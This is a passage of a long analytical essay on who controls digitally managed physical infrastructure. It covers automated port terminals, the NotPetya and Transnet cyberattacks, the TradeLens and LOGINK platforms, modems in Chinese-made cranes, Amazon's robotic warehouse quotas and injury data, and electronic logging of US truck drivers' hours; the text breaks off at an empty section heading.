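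No single company runs all the digital systems at Maasvlakte II. APM Terminals directs the yard with software it bought and crane controls supplied by ABB, but it does not control customs or Portbase. Konecranes makes the automated guided vehicles, and Forkliftaction's *Maasvlakte II (MVII) terminal places large AGV order* (2024) reports an order for 71 more, which will bring the fleet to over 140. Inside the terminal, however, APM Terminals has almost complete control over operations. If it prefers to unload ships quickly and make trucks wait, the machines will carry that out, whereas dockers or crane drivers might have objected.

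### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed most of Maersk's computer systems. It arrived in a compromised update to MeDoc, Ukrainian accounting software (Babumba, 2026, *Maersk NotPetya Cyberattack (2017)*). NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the data it wiped. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, which was at war with Ukraine, so Maersk was probably not the intended target.

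Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack disabled 17 of APM Terminals' 76 terminals, including those at Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Mumbai. Ports could not accept new arrivals, and exporters and importers did not know where their cargo was, according to Fortune (2017). Staff took bookings through private email accounts and WhatsApp, and taped paper documents to containers, which gave each container a record that people could read without a computer.

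Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. According to Business Knowledge's *Maersk's NotPetya Meltdown*, the company rebuilt from one surviving piece of identity infrastructure, the records of what each user and machine is allowed to do. Greenberg traced this to a server in Ghana that escaped the attack because a power cut had already disconnected it. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

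Snabe also said that volume fell by only 20 percent while the company was operating essentially without IT, as Supply Chain Dive reports. Manual work explains only part of how Maersk kept moving the other 80 percent over the ten days. Ships already at sea kept sailing with cargo that needed no new paperwork, and some systems recovered early. Maersk was taking online bookings again by the Friday, three days after the attack, and by Sunday APM Terminals said that all its terminals had resumed work. The figure is therefore good evidence that a shipping line can survive a few days of working on paper, but not that it could do so for a month.

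Unlike the ransomware attack on the airports' MUSE software, NotPetya gave its makers no bargaining power, because they had nothing to sell.

### Durban in 2021 and 2026

The most recent comparable shutdown began on 4 December 2026, when Transnet Port Terminals, a state-owned South African company, found malware on one of its terminal operating systems. Transnet isolated the system as a precaution, which disrupted all five of its container terminals. Two days later, according to Cyprus Mail's *South Africa’s Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026), it declared force majeure, which allows a company to suspend contractual obligations because of events outside its control.

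Blueconomy's *Sudafrica* reports that terminals stopped processing ordinary containers but continued with refrigerated ones, and asked hauliers to take their other trucks away. This was a sensible use of a limited fallback, because refrigerated goods such as frozen fish can spoil. It also required Transnet to know which containers were refrigerated.

In July 2021 a cyberattack disabled Transnet's terminals, email and websites, and affected its payroll. The terminals could not track containers and went back to manual work, while trucks queued at the gates and ships were stuck at the docks. Daily Maverick's *Transnet lifts force majeure on ports after operations normalise following cyberattack* (2021) describes the terminals as "running blind" and at risk of losing cargo. Transnet declared force majeure, which lasted a week.

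Transnet's detection seems to have been better in 2026. The company says it contained the malware and lost no data, and there is no sign of ransomware. But this did not keep ordinary cargo moving, because stopping the malware meant switching off the software that the terminals needed. Transnet was still restoring the system on 6 December.

Under force majeure, customers bear much of the loss, as neighbours did in the example of the port that stopped checking its cranes. This also weakens the incentive to pay for a better fallback.

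Other recent attacks have stopped trucks more than ships. In November 2023 the port company DP World cut its Australian terminals off from the internet after finding an intruder, stranding as many as 30,000 containers over a weekend. Cranes at Fremantle kept loading and unloading ships, as Dark Reading's *Australian Ports Resume Operation After Crippling Cyber Disruption* reports, but trucks could not enter or leave. In August 2026 an attack on North Carolina's ports delayed the opening of their gates and forced them to process cargo manually for a time. A crew can unload a ship from one printed plan, whereas every truck needs its own release from customs and the shipping line. Without trucks, a port can keep unloading only until its yard is full.

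The Australian attack also coincided with a labour dispute. Union action was already delaying cargo by seven to ten days, according to The Maritime Executive's *DP World Australia Resumes Terminal Ops After “Serious” Cyber Incident* (2023). The union, which unlike the intruder could use disruption as a bargaining tool, took further action after the computers recovered.

### The terminal that escaped

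Durban Gateway was unaffected by the malware in December 2026 because it ran its own systems. Until August, it had used an older version of Navis run centrally by Transnet, before switching to Navis N4. International Container Terminal Services Inc (ICTSI), a Philippine company, had taken over management in January, with Transnet keeping 51 percent of the business. If the switch had come six months later, the malware might have stopped a terminal that handles between 40 and 60 percent of South Africa's containers, depending on the estimate.

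But becoming independent may have severely disrupted the terminal's work. The switch was supposed to take 12 hours. Between 14 August and 10 September, the terminal handled about 30 percent less cargo than its average over the previous four months, according to figures from freight forwarders in Daily Maverick's *Durban’s latest port crisis fuels doubt in Transnet tie-up with private sector* (2026). In November ships were waiting up to 20 days. The car-parts maker Metair flew in components to keep its customers' factories running, and containers of antibiotics and blood-pressure drugs were delayed.

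Transnet and ICTSI disagree about the cause of the Durban backlog. In The Rio Times' *Durban Port Backlog to Last Into January* (2026), Transnet's chief operating officer, Solly Letsoalo, blamed an operating-system failure in August, during the peak of the citrus season. In The Citizen's *Why Durban's busiest container terminal ground to a crawl*, an unnamed source at ICTSI said the switch went smoothly but coincided with wet weather and the breakdown of about half the machines that move containers around the yard. The yard also had no Wi-Fi when ICTSI arrived, which made it hard to keep records up to date.

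ICTSI blames the old equipment, much of which Transnet handed over, while Transnet blames the software ICTSI introduced. Both may be partly right. The terminal's records could help settle the question. If working machines often stood idle waiting for instructions, the software was the main problem, but if instructions piled up for lack of working machines, the main problem was the breakdowns.

How long recovery takes depends on spare capacity. A terminal that receives *f* containers a day and can handle *f + s* needs *f/s* days to clear the backlog from each day it loses. Durban Gateway was recently handling about 3,000 containers a day, roughly as many as arrived, so its backlog of 30,000 would not shrink at that rate. At 3,500 a day it would clear the backlog in 60 days, and at 4,000 in 30. Reaching those rates takes working cranes and vehicles, and people to repair them. ICTSI has put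 maintenance crews on site around the clock and ordered new machines, which will not start arriving until 2027. This supports Timothy B. Lee's point that software that directs physical work still depends on people to repair the equipment.

### TradeLens

A port can limit the damage from an attack by separating its systems from its neighbours', but a single container's journey involves many companies' systems. Maersk and IBM tried to connect these systems with TradeLens, a platform launched in 2018 for sharing shipping documents and tracking data. It used a blockchain, a shared record in which one member cannot secretly alter past entries. This could reassure rivals that Maersk would not tamper with their data, but they would still be using a platform that Maersk partly owned.

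Rolf Habben Jansen, head of the German shipping line Hapag-Lloyd, objected in 2018 that an industry platform controlled by one or two companies was a contradiction. Several of Maersk's large rivals, including Hapag-Lloyd, nevertheless agreed to join TradeLens in 2019. Hapag-Lloyd also became a shareholder in a competing network. In November 2022 Maersk announced that it would close TradeLens because it had not achieved full cooperation across the industry and was not commercially viable.

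Firms seem to resist a digital layer that a competitor owns, but TradeLens is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, since the biggest holdouts eventually signed up. It might have failed even under neutral ownership. If a shipment involved five parties and each had an independent 60 percent chance of using the platform, only about 8 percent of shipments would have a complete record (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). At 90 percent, the share would still be only 59 percent. Customers had little reason to pay for incomplete records, and a year's delay in recruiting rivals would have left many records incomplete.

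Rivals mainly risked losing influence over their terms of business, which is a form of the power to steer. A platform's owner could set data formats and fees to suit itself, and might learn about competitors' customers if its safeguards failed. TradeLens never had much power to halt. When it closed in early 2023, containers kept moving through the older systems, and control stayed divided among the shipping lines, ports and customs authorities.

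### LOGINK

The Chinese government paid for LOGINK, a platform that began in Zhejiang province in 2007 as a way to track trucks and standardise documents. China's transport ministry later promoted it abroad. It was free, but users had to adopt its standards to exchange data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *LOGINK* (2022) counted partnerships with more than 20 ports worldwide. LOGINK said it provided satellite positions for over five million trucks in China.

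The commission, which advises the US Congress, warned that Beijing could use LOGINK to follow American military cargo on commercial ships, find weak points in supply chains and help Chinese companies undercut foreign ones. Most of these fears are about legibility. A government that knew where a weapons shipment was could try to delay it, although LOGINK itself could not hold back a container. A separate fear, about steering, was that LOGINK's standards could make it easier for Chinese logistics firms than for their competitors to enter a market.

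In December 2023 Congress barred the Pentagon from contracting with organisations that supply data to LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed platform. The law also forbids government agencies and port authorities that receive federal grants, among others, from using LOGINK, and it covers similar platforms, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Prohibited Platforms*. Business Standard reported that no American port had a LOGINK contract when the ban passed. The ban was therefore precautionary, and its domestic effect cannot be measured by counting ports that left. China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of politicising trade and said that the platform promoted coordination.

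By 2026 LOGINK's foreign business had largely collapsed. *US Said China Was Priming A Trade Superweapon. Then It Vanished*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, found that LOGINK's website had gone offline around 2024 and that it had left an international association of port data systems after it stopped paying dues. A reporter who visited its offices in Wenzhou found them dark, with the computer cabling stripped out. The company behind the offices faced at least 39 court claims for a total of about $1.3 million.

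Portbase signed a memorandum with LOGINK in 2019 but never went beyond exploratory talks, partly because the Dutch government asked questions about them. Political pressure therefore seems to have had some effect, but it does not explain why a platform with support from China's cabinet could not pay its bills. Reuters could not establish the reason. China has not abandoned the idea at home, where the transport ministry called in June 2026 for LOGINK to be connected to more domestic data.

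The foreign data seem to have been less revealing than Washington feared. Japanese and South Korean officials said they had shared ships' arrival and departure times and information on loading and unloading, but not what the containers held. Such data are useful to a competitor, but they do not show which containers hold weapons.

Japan's experience is also a small test of how much LOGINK's users depend on it. Japan's access to the platform's data stopped without notice, and officials could not reach anyone in China to ask why. This would have been a serious crisis if Japanese ports had relied on the data to release cargo, but the loss became public only when Reuters asked about it more than a year later. The Baker Institute's *China's LOGINK Logistics Platform and Its Strategic Potential* had warned that Beijing might be about to create a valuable new dependency, but an operator has very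 little power over users who can lose its service so quietly.

### Chinese-made cranes

Cranes are harder to do without than a data service, and their production is much more concentrated. Chinese companies made more than 80 percent of the world's ship-to-shore cranes in 2019, according to an estimate the commission cites. The largest maker, Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), is state-owned. Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024) reports that many China hawks believe Beijing could disable most of the cargo cranes in the United States.

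In September 2024 two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation into the cranes. They found that ZPMC cranes at certain American ports had cellular modems that the ports had not requested and that were not in the contracts. The investigators said the modems were intended to collect usage data, and called them a significant backdoor. They also found that ZPMC had repeatedly asked for remote access to its cranes. Many contracts let other suppliers send critical components to ZPMC for installation, so ZPMC could still handle a crane's controls even if they were bought from a European company.

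ZPMC told the committees in an April 2024 letter that it was not responsible for installing the modems. It had also told them that it could not answer written questions without consulting the Chinese government, and a law firm acting for it later said that Chinese law required Beijing's approval, according to the Houston Herald. The company's refusal to answer questions on its own authority is better evidence of Beijing's hold over it than the modems are.

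The public evidence shows that the modems existed and that ZPMC wanted remote access, but it does not show who installed the modems or that anyone used one to stop a crane. The Record noted that the report did not specify exactly what kind of modems they were. The report's classified annex might contain more evidence, but the public cannot assess it.

Remote access also helps with maintenance. A manufacturer that can read a crane's fault codes from Shanghai can tell a port which part to replace, and Durban showed how much a port can lose when its machines are out of action. The connection gives the manufacturer control of the crane only if it can carry commands as well as data. A port could test this by taking one crane out of service and having engineers try to stop it through the modem. If the modem can only read a counter of working hours, removing it is a reasonable precaution, but the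 manufacturer could not have used it to stop the crane. If the engineers succeed, the next step would be to test whether the same command works on cranes at other ports.

Even a working switch would be hard for Beijing to use for bargaining. Stopping one port's cranes would lead other ports to disconnect theirs, and would block Chinese exports along with other goods. The switch would be more useful in a war, when delaying military supplies by a few days might be worth those losses. Ports can reduce the risk by removing unexplained modems and keeping crane controls off outside networks, which is far cheaper than replacing the cranes.

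A crane's controls register a container's weight and position, but not its contents. Someone who could only stop the crane would therefore have to delay the whole ship to hold up one shipment of weapons. Stopping that shipment alone would also require access to the cargo records, which at a typical port belong to the shipping line, the terminal and customs. A foreign government that could both read the records and stop the crane would be much more dangerous than one that could do only one of these.

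## Amazon's warehouses

Unlike a shipping container, which holds the same cargo from the factory to the shop, a shelf in one of Amazon's robotic warehouses can hold a mix of goods, such as a toaster, a novel and shampoo, and both its contents and its position can change within a day. Amazon runs more than 200 fulfilment centres in the United States, which store goods and pick customers' orders from them. The company accounts for 37 percent of American warehouse employment, according to NELP (2024), a workers' rights organisation. The evidence on how people adapt to machines is much better for Amazon's warehouses than for airports or ports, because so many people there do the same closely measured task.

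### A floor for robots

In a conventional warehouse, a picker walks along the aisles and takes ordered items off the shelves. Kiva Systems reversed this with low robots that drive under a shelving unit, called a pod, lift it and carry it to a picker who stays at a station (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008, *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*). Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 and had its first robotic fulfilment centre running by 2014.

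The robots follow a grid of markers on the floor, and fences keep people out. Wurman and colleagues say that this "controlled, known environment" greatly simplified the design, whereas robots for search and rescue were still far from affordable. The floor is therefore an envelope in Floridi's sense. Workers sometimes have to go in, for example to pick up something that has fallen off a pod. Amazon makes them machine-legible too, by giving them a vest that signals to the robots to slow down.

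Robots now drive where pickers used to walk, so this envelope did exclude people. Many pickers were glad to walk less, but Kiva's main selling point was that warehouses would need fewer of them. Its founders estimated that a bookseller shipping 100,000 boxes a day could replace 75 workers at a time with 25 workers and about 200 robots, and save $2 million a year in wages.

### Shelves that only software can search

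When 50 tubes of toothpaste arrive at an Amazon warehouse, they may end up in 50 different places, Quartz explains. Software chooses the pod, and a worker finds a space on it. Workers once had to scan the space by hand, but Amazon says machine learning now registers it automatically.

Scattering the stock makes a pod that holds toothpaste more likely to also hold something else customers have ordered. *Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers Enables Humans and Robots* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) explains how Amazon's software uses this. The software selects orders due soon, determines which pods can supply them, and sends each pod to a station. The resulting schedule covers tens of minutes of work, but the robots carry out only the first minute before the software calculates a new schedule with the latest orders. Redesigning this software cut the distance robots travelled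 per item by 62 percent and saved Amazon half a billion dollars on robots.

The same scattering makes it very hard for workers to find items without the system. Suppose a warehouse has 10,000 pods, 50 of them hold toothpaste, and the record of their contents is lost. A worker searching pods at random would have to check (10,000 + 1)/(50 + 1), or about 196, on average to find a tube. At a minute per pod, that takes more than three hours. In a conventional warehouse, a worker who knows the aisles could walk straight to the toothpaste.

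A recent copy of the database would help a lot. If the robots stopped, the pods would stay where they were, and a printed list of their positions and contents would be accurate until people started moving things. Staff would still have to reach pods that stand in blocks laid out for robots. For most failures, Amazon can more cheaply send the order from another building, unless the buildings share the software that fails. On 7 December 2021, an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business disrupted its warehouses and left delivery drivers without the app that gave them their routes.

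### An item every eight seconds

At a picking station, a screen shows the worker which item to take, and a light can mark its place on the pod. The worker takes the item, scans it and puts it in a container, and the screen shows the next one. An investigation by the news organisation Reveal found that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in conventional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). Some of that increase requires no extra effort from workers, because they no longer have to walk to the items.

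The fullest account of how Amazon measures this work is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee under Senator Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and received 285 documents from Amazon. The interviews are weak evidence of how common a problem is, because people who come forward in an investigation of injuries are probably unhappier than most. They are stronger evidence of how the system works, particularly when photographs of screens and Amazon's own files agree with them.

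Amazon tracks three main quantities. A worker's *rate* is the number of items handled per hour, and pickers told the committee about targets as high as 450, or one item every eight seconds. *Takt time* is the average time between scans. One worker's screen counted up from zero after each scan, and he had to average 13 seconds or less over the shift. That average included any time he spent stretching, in the toilet or waiting for someone to fix a machine. *Unknown idle time* is time when no work is recorded and the worker has not explained why.

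Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas, and told members of Congress in 2020 that it had "target performance expectations" instead. The numbers do vary between buildings, jobs and seasons. But a photograph in the Senate report shows a whiteboard with an expected rate of 600 packages an hour for one packing job, which a worker would reasonably take as a quota.

### Who gives the warning

Amazon told the committee that it compares entry-level workers each week with others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 percent may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says it dismisses very few people this way. Nobody can be sure what speed is safe, because even if everyone works a tenth faster, 5 percent are still at the bottom. If all the workers were equally good and luck decided the order, each would be in the bottom 5 percent two or three times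 a year on average.

According to an internal document from 2020, the rule applied only if the worker's rate was also half the expected rate or less, so someone with a target of 300 would have to fall to 150. The committee did not know whether this condition still applied in 2024. Without it, the rule puts pressure on everyone rather than mainly on very slow workers.

Software records the scans, calculates the figures and ranks the workers. According to the committee, it also starts the disciplinary process. A manager then talks to the worker and can excuse some of the time. In December 2023, one worker had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and said it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and gave the worker a written warning for the other 34.

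Managers also have to follow software. In at least several warehouses, a program lists the workers each junior manager must check that day, usually the slowest. On one checklist, the manager records whether a packer takes less than a second to read the screen. But managers don't only act on what the computer finds. Early in the pandemic, when Amazon stopped disciplining people for speed and errors, managers wrote more warnings about behaviour, attendance and safety.

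Sometimes the system excludes people by mistake, as the No Fly List excluded Rahinah Ibrahim. The committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed.

### Fewer broken bones, more sprains

Robots could make warehouses safer by taking over the walking and heavy lifting, or more dangerous by leaving people with faster, more repetitive work. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found evidence of both in injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. Robotic sites had 40 percent fewer severe injuries, defined as those that make someone miss work, but 77 percent more non-severe ones.

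Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the ratio of non-severe to severe injuries. If a conventional site has *S* severe and *N* non-severe injuries, robots add 0.77*N* non-severe injuries and remove 0.40*S* severe ones. The total rises if *N* is more than about 0.52*S*, or roughly one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. But sprained wrists and broken hips count equally in the total, so a site could have more injuries and still be a better place to work.

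Robotic buildings may also differ from conventional ones in other ways, such as age or the goods they hold, so the researchers simultaneously compared robotic with conventional sites, busy with quieter periods, and sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures. Sprains and strains rose disproportionately at robotic sites during peaks such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. A faster pace could explain this pattern, but an old building with a bad floor could not easily do so, because it would be dangerous in quiet periods too.

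Workers also describe the pace as a problem. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (George Mason University, 2025) draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" but reported picking targets that were sometimes two or three times higher. Some said they burned out or "zoned out".

The result for severe injuries is less certain than it looks, because the classification depends on what Amazon does after an injury. A strained back counts as severe if the worker goes home for a week, but as non-severe if the worker gets light duties the next morning. Robotic sites might have more light work to offer. Comparing fractures alone would help, since whether a worker has broken a bone doesn't depend on the job they do the next day.

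This difference in definition also explains an apparent contradiction. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 percent more than at its other sites, according to OnLabor. The coalition counted injuries that led to light duties as serious, whereas Burtch and colleagues counted them as non-severe.

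Amazon says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites of both injuries that kept people off work and all *recordable* injuries, broadly those that need more than first aid. The lower rate of injuries that kept people off work fits the study, but the lower recordable rate is hard to interpret. Amazon uses robots mainly in buildings for smaller items and stores bulky goods elsewhere, so the difference may partly reflect what workers lift.

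### The dispute over speed

Amazon recorded 6.54 injuries per 100 workers across all its American warehouses in 2023, compared with 4.8 for the whole warehouse industry. Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, where the rate was 5.4. But it owns 168 of the 255 warehouses of that size, so that rate mostly reflects Amazon's own injuries.

Amazon called the Senate report's premise fundamentally flawed. It argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its warehouses became more productive, and that this had not happened over the previous five years. Its injury rate fell by 27 percent between 2019 and 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the 2023 rate was only about 10 percent below the 2017 rate.

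A falling injury rate also doesn't show that speed is harmless, because other things improved. In 2022, for example, Amazon redesigned the workstations for one job, which it expected to reduce the risk factors for back injury by up to 53 percent. If better workstations prevent more injuries than faster work causes, injuries will fall even though slower work would reduce them further.

Amazon tested the effect of speed more directly in Project Soteria, an internal study that began in 2020. The study examined two temporary pandemic policies, which paused discipline for slow work and gave workers extra time off. The team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing productivity and on-time delivery. A second team later reviewed the work and suggested that injuries came from workers' "frailty". Amazon told the committee that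 the second analysis was the accurate one.

In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, calculated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of back injury became too high, and worked out how to keep people below that limit. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers' experience and decided not to adopt it.

The pandemic changed so much at once that Soteria's findings may be partly wrong, and the committee saw only some of the documents. Amazon could test these findings by choosing some warehouses at random, lowering their targets for six months and comparing injuries. The two projects are still the best evidence of who controls the pace. Executives chose between a higher and a lower limit, and the software could have enforced either.

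### DeepFleet and robots with arms

In July 2025, Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot and DeepFleet, a set of AI models meant to help coordinate its robots. Amazon Robotics explains in *DeepFleet* (2025) that the models learn from the past movements of hundreds of thousands of robots to predict what a fleet will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The researchers tested four model designs on seven warehouse floors that they had left out of the training data. In one test, the models forecast congestion, the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the loss is 20 percent. The best model's forecasts for the next minute were off by 3.4 percent of the true figure, so in this example it would predict about 19.3 or 20.7 percent. It was much worse at predicting the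 paths of individual robots, which were off by almost nine metres on average.

These experiments tested only prediction. The paper lists routing among the models' intended uses, and Amazon said at the launch that DeepFleet would make robots' journeys 10 percent faster. If it does, pickers might notice that pods arrive sooner, but DeepFleet directs robots behind a fence and doesn't set pickers' targets.

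Robots that handle individual items may change the work more. *Stow* (2025) describes one that uses force sensors as it pushes aside the items already on a pod and slides a new one in. One person checks the incoming goods and feeds three such robots. The robots add another source of record errors, since the database no longer matches the pod when an item falls or lands in the wrong place.

The New York Times, citing leaked documents, reported in October 2025 that Amazon's robotics team hoped to avoid more than 600,000 hires in the United States by 2033. Amazon said that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. Avoiding these hires would weaken the threat of a strike in the same way as dismissing workers.

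### Quota laws and private notebooks

California passed the first American law on warehouse quotas in 2021. The law requires employers to describe each quota to workers in writing, along with any penalty for missing it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. By December 2024, the Senate committee had counted four states that required employers to disclose quotas.

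These laws give workers information about their employer's quotas, whereas monitoring usually gives the employer information about workers. Employers can still set any quota that is compatible with breaks and safety. The laws' reach also depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, arguing that it had no fixed quotas and compared workers with their peers. If that argument succeeded, an employer could avoid the law by replacing "300 an hour" with "faster than the slowest 5 percent", which would leave workers knowing even less about what they have to do.

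The $5.9 million fine was large by the standards of American workplace law. In 2024, the federal safety regulator could fine a company at most about $16,000 for a serious violation. But Amazon made a profit of $36.9 billion in 2023, or about $5.9 million every hour and a half. A requirement to change the target would probably matter more to the company than a fine of that size. In May 2024, Senator Markey introduced a federal bill that would have gone further than disclosure by banning dangerous quotas (Office of Senator Markey, 2024).

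Some workers keep their own records because managers may ask about idle time days or weeks later, when nobody remembers what happened. One worker times everything on a watch, and another carries a notebook. These records let them dispute Amazon's version, but keeping them is extra work and requires workers to think about their day in the categories the software uses.

Other adaptations are dangerous. Workers told the committee that, to keep up, they skipped safety procedures such as using a ladder properly or asking for help to lift a heavy box. The procedures still formally apply, but workers who follow them risk a warning for being slow.

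### Compared with an assembly line

On a traditional assembly line, the belt moves at one speed, and everyone beside it has to keep up. At a picking station, the pod waits until the worker has finished with it. The station also produces a separate record for each worker, which shows small differences between people that the line hides. Wurman and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because no worker depends on the speed of the person before them, but it also makes a slow worker easy to single out.

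In *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) compared the two kinds of work at another American retailer, which he calls Sigma. He surveyed 1,506 workers at 16 warehouses that did the same job with robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Workers in robotic warehouses reported less say over their tasks, less use of their skills and lower job satisfaction than those in cart warehouses. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of workers in conveyor warehouses. Among people who worked directly with robots, those confined to a station were less satisfied than those who moved around with a robotic cart.

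The survey can't prove that the robots caused these differences, because Sigma did not assign them to warehouses at random. But Kowalski found little sign that Sigma had put them where jobs were already worse. The loss of skill is also easy to explain, because pickers with carts had to learn where things were. A warehouse would need that knowledge if its software failed. A Sigma employee who wrote training materials said that the older methods took several weeks to learn, while pickers could start with robots after an hour's instruction.

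Sigma's productivity standards did not differ significantly between robots, belts and carts. A company that uses robots therefore doesn't have to demand more of its workers, although robots make it easier. People at Amazon seem to adapt to the machine about as much as they would on an assembly line, with less walking, closer measurement and a pace that each worker has to defend alone.

Amazon's management controls the warehouse system. The software selects which pod comes next, and pickers have no sensible reason to dispute its choice. Managers decide whether a toilet break was too long, but the system flags workers for them to check. Executives set the required pace, and they rejected a limit on repetitions that Amazon's own researchers had proposed.

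## Electronic logging of truck drivers in the United States

Federal law limits the hours of American truck drivers. Since December 2017, most long-distance drivers have had to record their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD) connected to the truck's engine. Before that, they recorded them on paper, and many of them lied. The largest carriers had installed ELDs years before the law required them, so researchers could compare these carriers with those that switched only when they had to.

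### Eleven hours in fourteen

A truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work, and must then take 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). An ordinary break does not stop the 14-hour clock. The rule is meant to keep tired drivers off the road. It limits hours because inspectors cannot measure tiredness the way police measure alcohol.

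Hours worked are an imperfect measure of fatigue. In June 2014 a truck ran into a stationary limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. Before starting his shift, the truck driver had spent 12 hours driving his own car from Georgia to Delaware. A work log begins when the shift does, so it would have shown him starting work after time off. By one estimate, up to 20 percent of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but a National Academies panel concluded that there is too little information for a reliable figure.

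Levinson's *‘Data Driven’ Review* points out that truckers, employers and customers have dodged federal limits on hours since the limits were introduced in the 1930s. Most long-haul drivers are paid by the mile or the load, so the simplest way to earn more is to drive longer. Some also said that dispatchers, who assign loads and delivery times, gave them schedules they could not meet legally. Paper logs were so easy to falsify that people called them comic books. In surveys, between 40 and 75 percent of drivers admitted breaking the rules, depending on what counted as a violation.

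Congress ordered electronic logging in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, issued the detailed rule three years later. The rule took effect on 18 December 2017, with strict enforcement from 1 April 2018. The limits on drivers' hours stayed the same, so the industry's complaints about lost driving time suggest that some carriers had relied on breaking them.

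### What the device records

The device uses engine data to record when the engine starts and stops, how long it has run, how far the truck has gone and whether it is moving. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) also requires it to record the date, time and location at least once an hour while the truck is moving. The location need only be accurate to about a mile. This makes the driver's day legible in James C. Scott's sense, because an inspector who has never met her can check how long she has driven.

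The driver still has to enter what she does when the truck is parked, because the device cannot distinguish sleeping in the cab from helping to unload. If the truck has not moved for five minutes and she does not respond to a prompt within another minute, the device records her as on duty but not driving. Carriers have to keep documents such as receipts and delivery papers so that investigators can check these entries.

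The device does not detect whether a driver is tired, whether the next truck stop is full or why she spent all morning at a loading dock. She can drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window, so if she waits five hours at a warehouse, she can drive for only nine. At 60 miles an hour and a hypothetical rate of 50 cents a mile, the two lost hours cost her $60, and she may not be paid for the wait. The transport department's inspector general estimated that such delays cost drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

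Truck parking is scarce in most of the country. A driver who runs out of legal driving hours beside a full truck stop must either keep driving illegally or park somewhere that may be dangerous, such as the shoulder of a busy road.

The logging device cannot stop the truck, so it gives nobody a power to halt. If a driver exceeds the hours limit, the device records the violation, and an inspector who finds it can forbid her to drive until she has rested. This gives inspectors a power to refuse, but they do not check any one driver often.

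### More compliance, no fewer crashes

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), by the supply-chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, is the best-known study of the mandate. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, they used data on four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, which had mostly waited for the mandate, with eight large ones that had installed logging devices years earlier. Anything that affected all carriers equally, such as a bad winter, should not change the difference between the two groups.

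Compliance clearly improved. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MHL News, gives early results. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation of the hours rules, such as a false log or too many hours at the wheel, in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators, who run a single truck. This fell to 8.0 percent in the first months and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. Most citations in the days of paper logs had been for filling in the form wrongly, and Heavy Duty Trucking notes that these virtually disappeared. The fall in intentional violations shows that the improvement went beyond paperwork.

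But recorded violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, increased. Inspectors recorded an average of 248 a week by owner-operators in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018. The count also rose by 18.6 percent for carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent for large carriers, so the mandate probably did not cause all of the increase. The published paper puts the rise for one-truck carriers at 26 percent.

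Crashes did not fall after the electronic logging mandate. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that crashes rose from the previous year by 11.6 percent among owner-operators and 9 percent among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Large carriers had a slight drop that could have been chance. The study's conclusion was only that small carriers' crashes had not decreased and might have increased.

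This caution seems right, because 2018 was a boom year for freight. The researchers adjusted for the total volume of shipments and for newly registered carriers, but if existing small carriers took on more than their share of the extra loads, they would have had more crashes anyway.

The lack of a visible improvement also does not refute the government's forecast. FMCSA expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Crashes involving large trucks killed 4,761 people in 2017, so the forecast amounted to about half a percent of the deaths, far too few to show up in nine months of data. FMCSA valued the safety gain at under $600 million a year, against costs of over $1.8 billion. The mandate passed its cost-benefit test because FMCSA expected it to save another $2.4 billion in paperwork.

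### Forty minutes left and forty-five to go

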